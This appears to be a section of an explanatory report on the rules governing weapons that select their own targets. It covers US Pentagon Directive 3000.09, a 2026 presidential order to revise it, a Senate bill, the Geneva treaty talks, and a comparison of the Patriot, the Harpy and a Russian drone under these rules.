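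Most of the evidence about civilians concerns mistakes. According to the letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO's survey team thought that pilots had misidentified many civilian vehicles in Kosovo. The pilot who wrote for NDU Press saw Serbian forces driving civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules did not allow him to attack. Using these vehicles protected the troops but made real civilian vehicles look more suspicious. None of these accounts describes anyone marking civilian vehicles so that a weapon would attack them. Such marking may be possible at short range, because the printed patterns that failed in the desert made the software report objects that weren't there when Hartnett and colleagues photographed them close up with a phone.

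## The US directive and the Geneva talks: rules for weapons that choose targets

An army that knows how easily a weapon's target recognition can fail may test the weapon harder, restrict where it searches or decide not to use it. The army's own government mainly decides whether it has to do any of this, because no treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets. The United States has had its own rules since 2012, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. In Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed in November 2026 to draw up common rules, but did not settle whether the rules will be binding.

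### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term. What is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and the judgement may concern how, when, where and why to use it. The Congressional Research Service quotes this paper to correct news reports, which often take the directive to mean that a person must control the weapon by hand. A commander who sets a Harpy's search area, radar types and launch time has exercised judgement in the paper's sense, although he doesn't know which radar the drone will hit.

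The standard therefore rules out very little by itself, but the directive's more specific requirements are stricter. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A drone without a radio link can only break off. If false satellite signals have led it out of its search area, it must first detect that it has left. Testers must check that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a test range without jammers or dummies would not be enough.

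The directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official behind the 2023 revision, said so when he presented it and called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one, and partly for that reason judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

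The glossary largely clarifies what "specific target groups" means in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A group must be discrete, like a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, so a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank", does not qualify. An officer who sends a drone to attack any tank of one model in a valley is therefore using an autonomous weapon, and the stricter rules apply even if the officer calls all those tanks a group.

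### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval twice. The first approval, before formal development begins, must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second, before troops receive the weapon, must come from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Both approvals require a legal review. Before development, the officials must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made would presumably need only the second approval.

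The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of use from this senior review:

| Exempt use | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which the weapon is meant to select its own targets | A drone with terminal guidance only |
| Defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them | An operator supervises; equipment is the only target; the attack is urgent or massed | Phalanx, or Patriot defending an air base |
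| Defence of drones and crewless vessels | An operator supervises; equipment is the only target | A gun protecting a crewless boat |
| Non-lethal force that works without physical impact | Equipment is the only target | A device that jams drones |

The Congressional Research Service writes that semi-autonomous weapons may also need the review by senior officials, but the directive's text exempts them if they have no autonomous mode. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on design, testing, training and law.

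The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the targets are equipment, not people. A supervised gun that selected soldiers approaching a base would need senior approval, while the same gun set to select drones would not. The text doesn't specify whether an aircraft with a pilot in it counts as equipment. If it does, the exemption covers the kind of target that Patriots hit by mistake in 2003.

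Turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires approval, even if only the software changes. An autonomous weapon that officials have already approved needs approval again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Commanders may not make such changes in the field on their own authority. Outsiders cannot see which mode a drone is in, so for drones the rule works only if someone inside the armed forces reports the change.

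The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgency. The requirements on human judgement and testing still apply under a waiver, as does the duty to obey the law of war, but the senior reviewers no longer check whether the weapon meets them.

It is hard to tell how well the review works, because no weapon is publicly known to have gone through it. Lawfare, an American legal publication, cites a 2019 congressional report to that effect and found no evidence of a change since. Few weapons may have needed review, because the exemptions cover homing missiles and the main air-defence systems. Reviews may also have taken place in secret. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved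 and deployed, and to notify Congress of any waiver. This information may not become public.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. By early December there was no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

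The memorandum gives few clues about what the new version will contain. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllable as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. A Harpy could hardly meet that definition after launch, but it may not count as AI, because it compares radar signals with a stored library. Instead of repeating the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the memorandum refers to the chain of command and the accountability of commanders, which an army could preserve even if it removed human approval from individual attacks.

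Other documents suggest that the Pentagon is preparing for less human approval. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

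A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A Phalanx or a Patriot in automatic mode selects targets and fires without a person's order, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes older software or if switching on the automatic mode counts as the human decision.

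According to CSIS, the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, some 240 times as much. If even a small part of that pays for weapons that select their own targets, the four officials will have many more reviews to do, or a stronger reason to narrow the review requirement.

Bondar and Mande's proposal to include targeting software would widen the American rules. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced three days after the memorandum, would also widen them. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because the definition uses "or" instead of "and", a weapon that only identifies targets by itself would qualify. A literal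 reading would include many homing missiles, which the bill elsewhere classifies as semi-autonomous, so a court or a military lawyer would have to reconcile the two definitions.

The bill's practical requirements would change more than its definition would. If a crewless weapon lost its radio link, it could not then select a target that no authorised person had chosen, a restriction the 2023 directive doesn't include. The bill's rule would ban the method Russia reportedly used in Zaporizhzhia, and probably an American Harpy, if having no link counts as having lost it. Terminal guidance would remain legal because the operator has already chosen the target.

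The bill would also require the armed forces to keep records of targeting data, the software's decision logic and the operators' actions. These records would show whether a person or the drone picked the target in an attack like the one the UN panel described in Libya. Operators would have to receive timely information about the quality of the data behind a proposal. The staff who reviewed the school at Minab did not have that information. The bill went to the Senate's Armed Services Committee and is not law.

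### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks became formal in 2017, when the convention's members set up a group of government experts. The group agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026. At their review conference from 16 to 21 November, the members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention or something weaker.

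António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nonetheless called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The Red Cross said that governments had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. After twelve years, governments have committed themselves for the first time to writing rules, but they postponed deciding whether the rules will be binding, the question that has divided them throughout.

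The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding protocol in 2028, as it could have in 2026. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside it, as governments did with the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. That treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the main producers of autonomous weapons might well stay out.

### Why they disagree

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose behaviour is unpredictable and those that directly target people. It would restrict the rest. The UN leadership also wants both prohibitions and restrictions. Supporters of a ban argue that a commander cannot obey the law of war with a weapon whose effects he cannot foresee, and that sensor readings should not determine which person is killed. They also worry that nobody would be held responsible for a wrongful attack.

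Many governments want a treaty, but far fewer want to ban autonomous weapons altogether. In October 2026, 163 states, about 84 per cent of the UN's members, supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations. About 30 have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government can vote for negotiations while hoping for mild rules, so the 163 votes show support for negotiating more than for any particular text.

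The United States does not support a ban. Like Russia, it has argued that the existing law of war is enough, because that law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. It also argues that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians, and that it may have to develop such weapons if its rivals do. It has preferred a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

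The argument about accuracy is strongest for weapons that home in on a target someone has chosen, because better steering means fewer stray explosions. A weapon that searches for its own target must also select the right object, and precise steering doesn't protect the people in a lorry it has selected by mistake. Disagreement among lawyers weakens the argument about existing law. Sari and the Red Cross read the same treaty duty to verify targets, but disagree on whether a commander must complete the checks before launch. Without agreement on that, governments can each claim to obey the law while using the same weapon in very different ways.

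Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One of them said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. Britain said in 2017 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the statement restricted it little.

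The official's point about adversaries has some support, since Russia has apparently used drones that select targets without a link to an operator. This shows that Russia is willing to use such drones, but not that they work better. Evidence that armies lose battles because a person has to choose the targets would be a stronger reason to drop the requirement. But even in Ukraine, where jamming is heavy, a person still chooses the target at the start of nearly all AI-guided attacks.

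### Three weapons under both sets of rules

The directive applies only to American forces. Of the three weapons compared here, the Harpy is Israeli and the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia was Russian, so the comparison assumes that an American unit wanted to acquire each weapon. The Geneva talks have not produced finished rules, so the table uses the definition in the experts' June 2026 draft and the Red Cross's proposed treaty.

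| | Patriot on auto-fire | Harpy | Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class under the directive | Supervised autonomous | Autonomous, without supervision | Autonomous, unless people had chosen a discrete group of tanks |
| Senior review | Not for defending bases or vehicles with people in them | Yes | Yes, if autonomous |
| June 2026 draft in Geneva | Probably covered | Covered | Covered, unless people had determined the group of targets |
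| Red Cross proposal | Restrictions | Probably restrictions | A ban if its behaviour counts as unpredictable |

The directive is most lenient towards Patriot, although Patriot has the worst documented record of the three in hitting friendly aircraft. Patriot is exempt from senior review because a battery under missile attack has a minute or less to respond, its crew can intervene, and it defends a place its own side controls. But the accidents of 2003 happened under these same conditions. The tests the directive requires might have forced the Army to stop Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but testers had already reported that fault before the war and nobody acted on it. A senior review would have put the problem before officials outside the Army.

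Once officials had classified the Harpy drone, American reviewers would ask whether the commander can limit where and how long it operates, and whether its design takes account of people near a radar. They could approve it for a desert and refuse it for a city. The Red Cross proposal would instead set such limits in an international rule, which a government could not waive by citing urgent need.

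Nobody knows in advance exactly which targets nearly all autonomous weapons will hit, yet the Red Cross proposes only restrictions for some of them. In a ban on unpredictable weapons, "unpredictable" must therefore mean something narrower, such as software whose users cannot foresee what kinds of object it will attack. By that test, a Harpy with a short list of military radars is fairly predictable, even though nobody knows which radar it will hit.

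The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three civilians, but according to the investigators its software was searching for propane tanks. A treaty that banned only weapons that directly target people would therefore not have covered it. Such a treaty would have covered the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, if they attacked soldiers as their supplier described, and a Kargu-2 that searched for people.

The American reviewers would have had several grounds to reject the Zaporizhzhia drone. It failed to avoid a building in its path, nobody could give it further instructions, and anyone who recovered one could read its code. A lawyer would first have had to ask whether a petrol station in a city was a lawful target. The American and Russian governments would point out that this question comes from existing law, but that law did not stop the attack.

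The directive sets design, testing and training requirements for weapons with ordinary terminal guidance, which the June draft would leave out because a person has chosen the specific target. The American rules cover more kinds of weapon than the draft, but they apply to only one country's armed forces, and the deputy secretary can waive part of them.

### What the rules require against hacking

The directive's list of possible causes of a weapon's failure includes human error and "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys". A weapon that attacks a wooden decoy of a rocket launcher has therefore failed in the directive's sense, even if every part worked as designed.

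The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, a term that here also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The Pentagon requires the armed forces to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

The US directive requires the armed forces to protect weapons against tampering and intrusion, and to test them repeatedly against cyberattack. AI in a weapon must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". After troops receive the weapon, someone must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Developers must also be able to reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. That would help against a flaw that many weapons share, but intruders could also attack the system that delivers the new software. All of these requirements except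 quick reprogramming also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, even though those weapons are exempt from the senior review.

The June 2026 memorandum adds that companies must not be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is mainly a precaution against suppliers, but it could also block one route for hackers, since an intruder who breaks into a company can use whatever access the company has.

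The Geneva talks have produced much less on this subject. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven non-binding principles. Under one of them, governments should consider safeguards against hacking and false data when they develop or acquire such weapons. That principle sets no standard for the safeguards and does not require tests.

Detailed requirements have not guaranteed secure weapons in the United States either. The directive was in force for nearly all of the period when Pentagon teams broke into almost every major weapon they tested, though GAO did not reveal how many of those weapons the directive covered. An October 2026 GAO audit suggests that the Pentagon still has trouble following its own guidance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 military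 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

Ten projects are a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Even so, the directive relies on monitoring to find weaknesses that appear only after troops receive a weapon, such as a new kind of decoy. The division that teaches staff to apply the responsible-AI principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had hired three, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the remaining posts.
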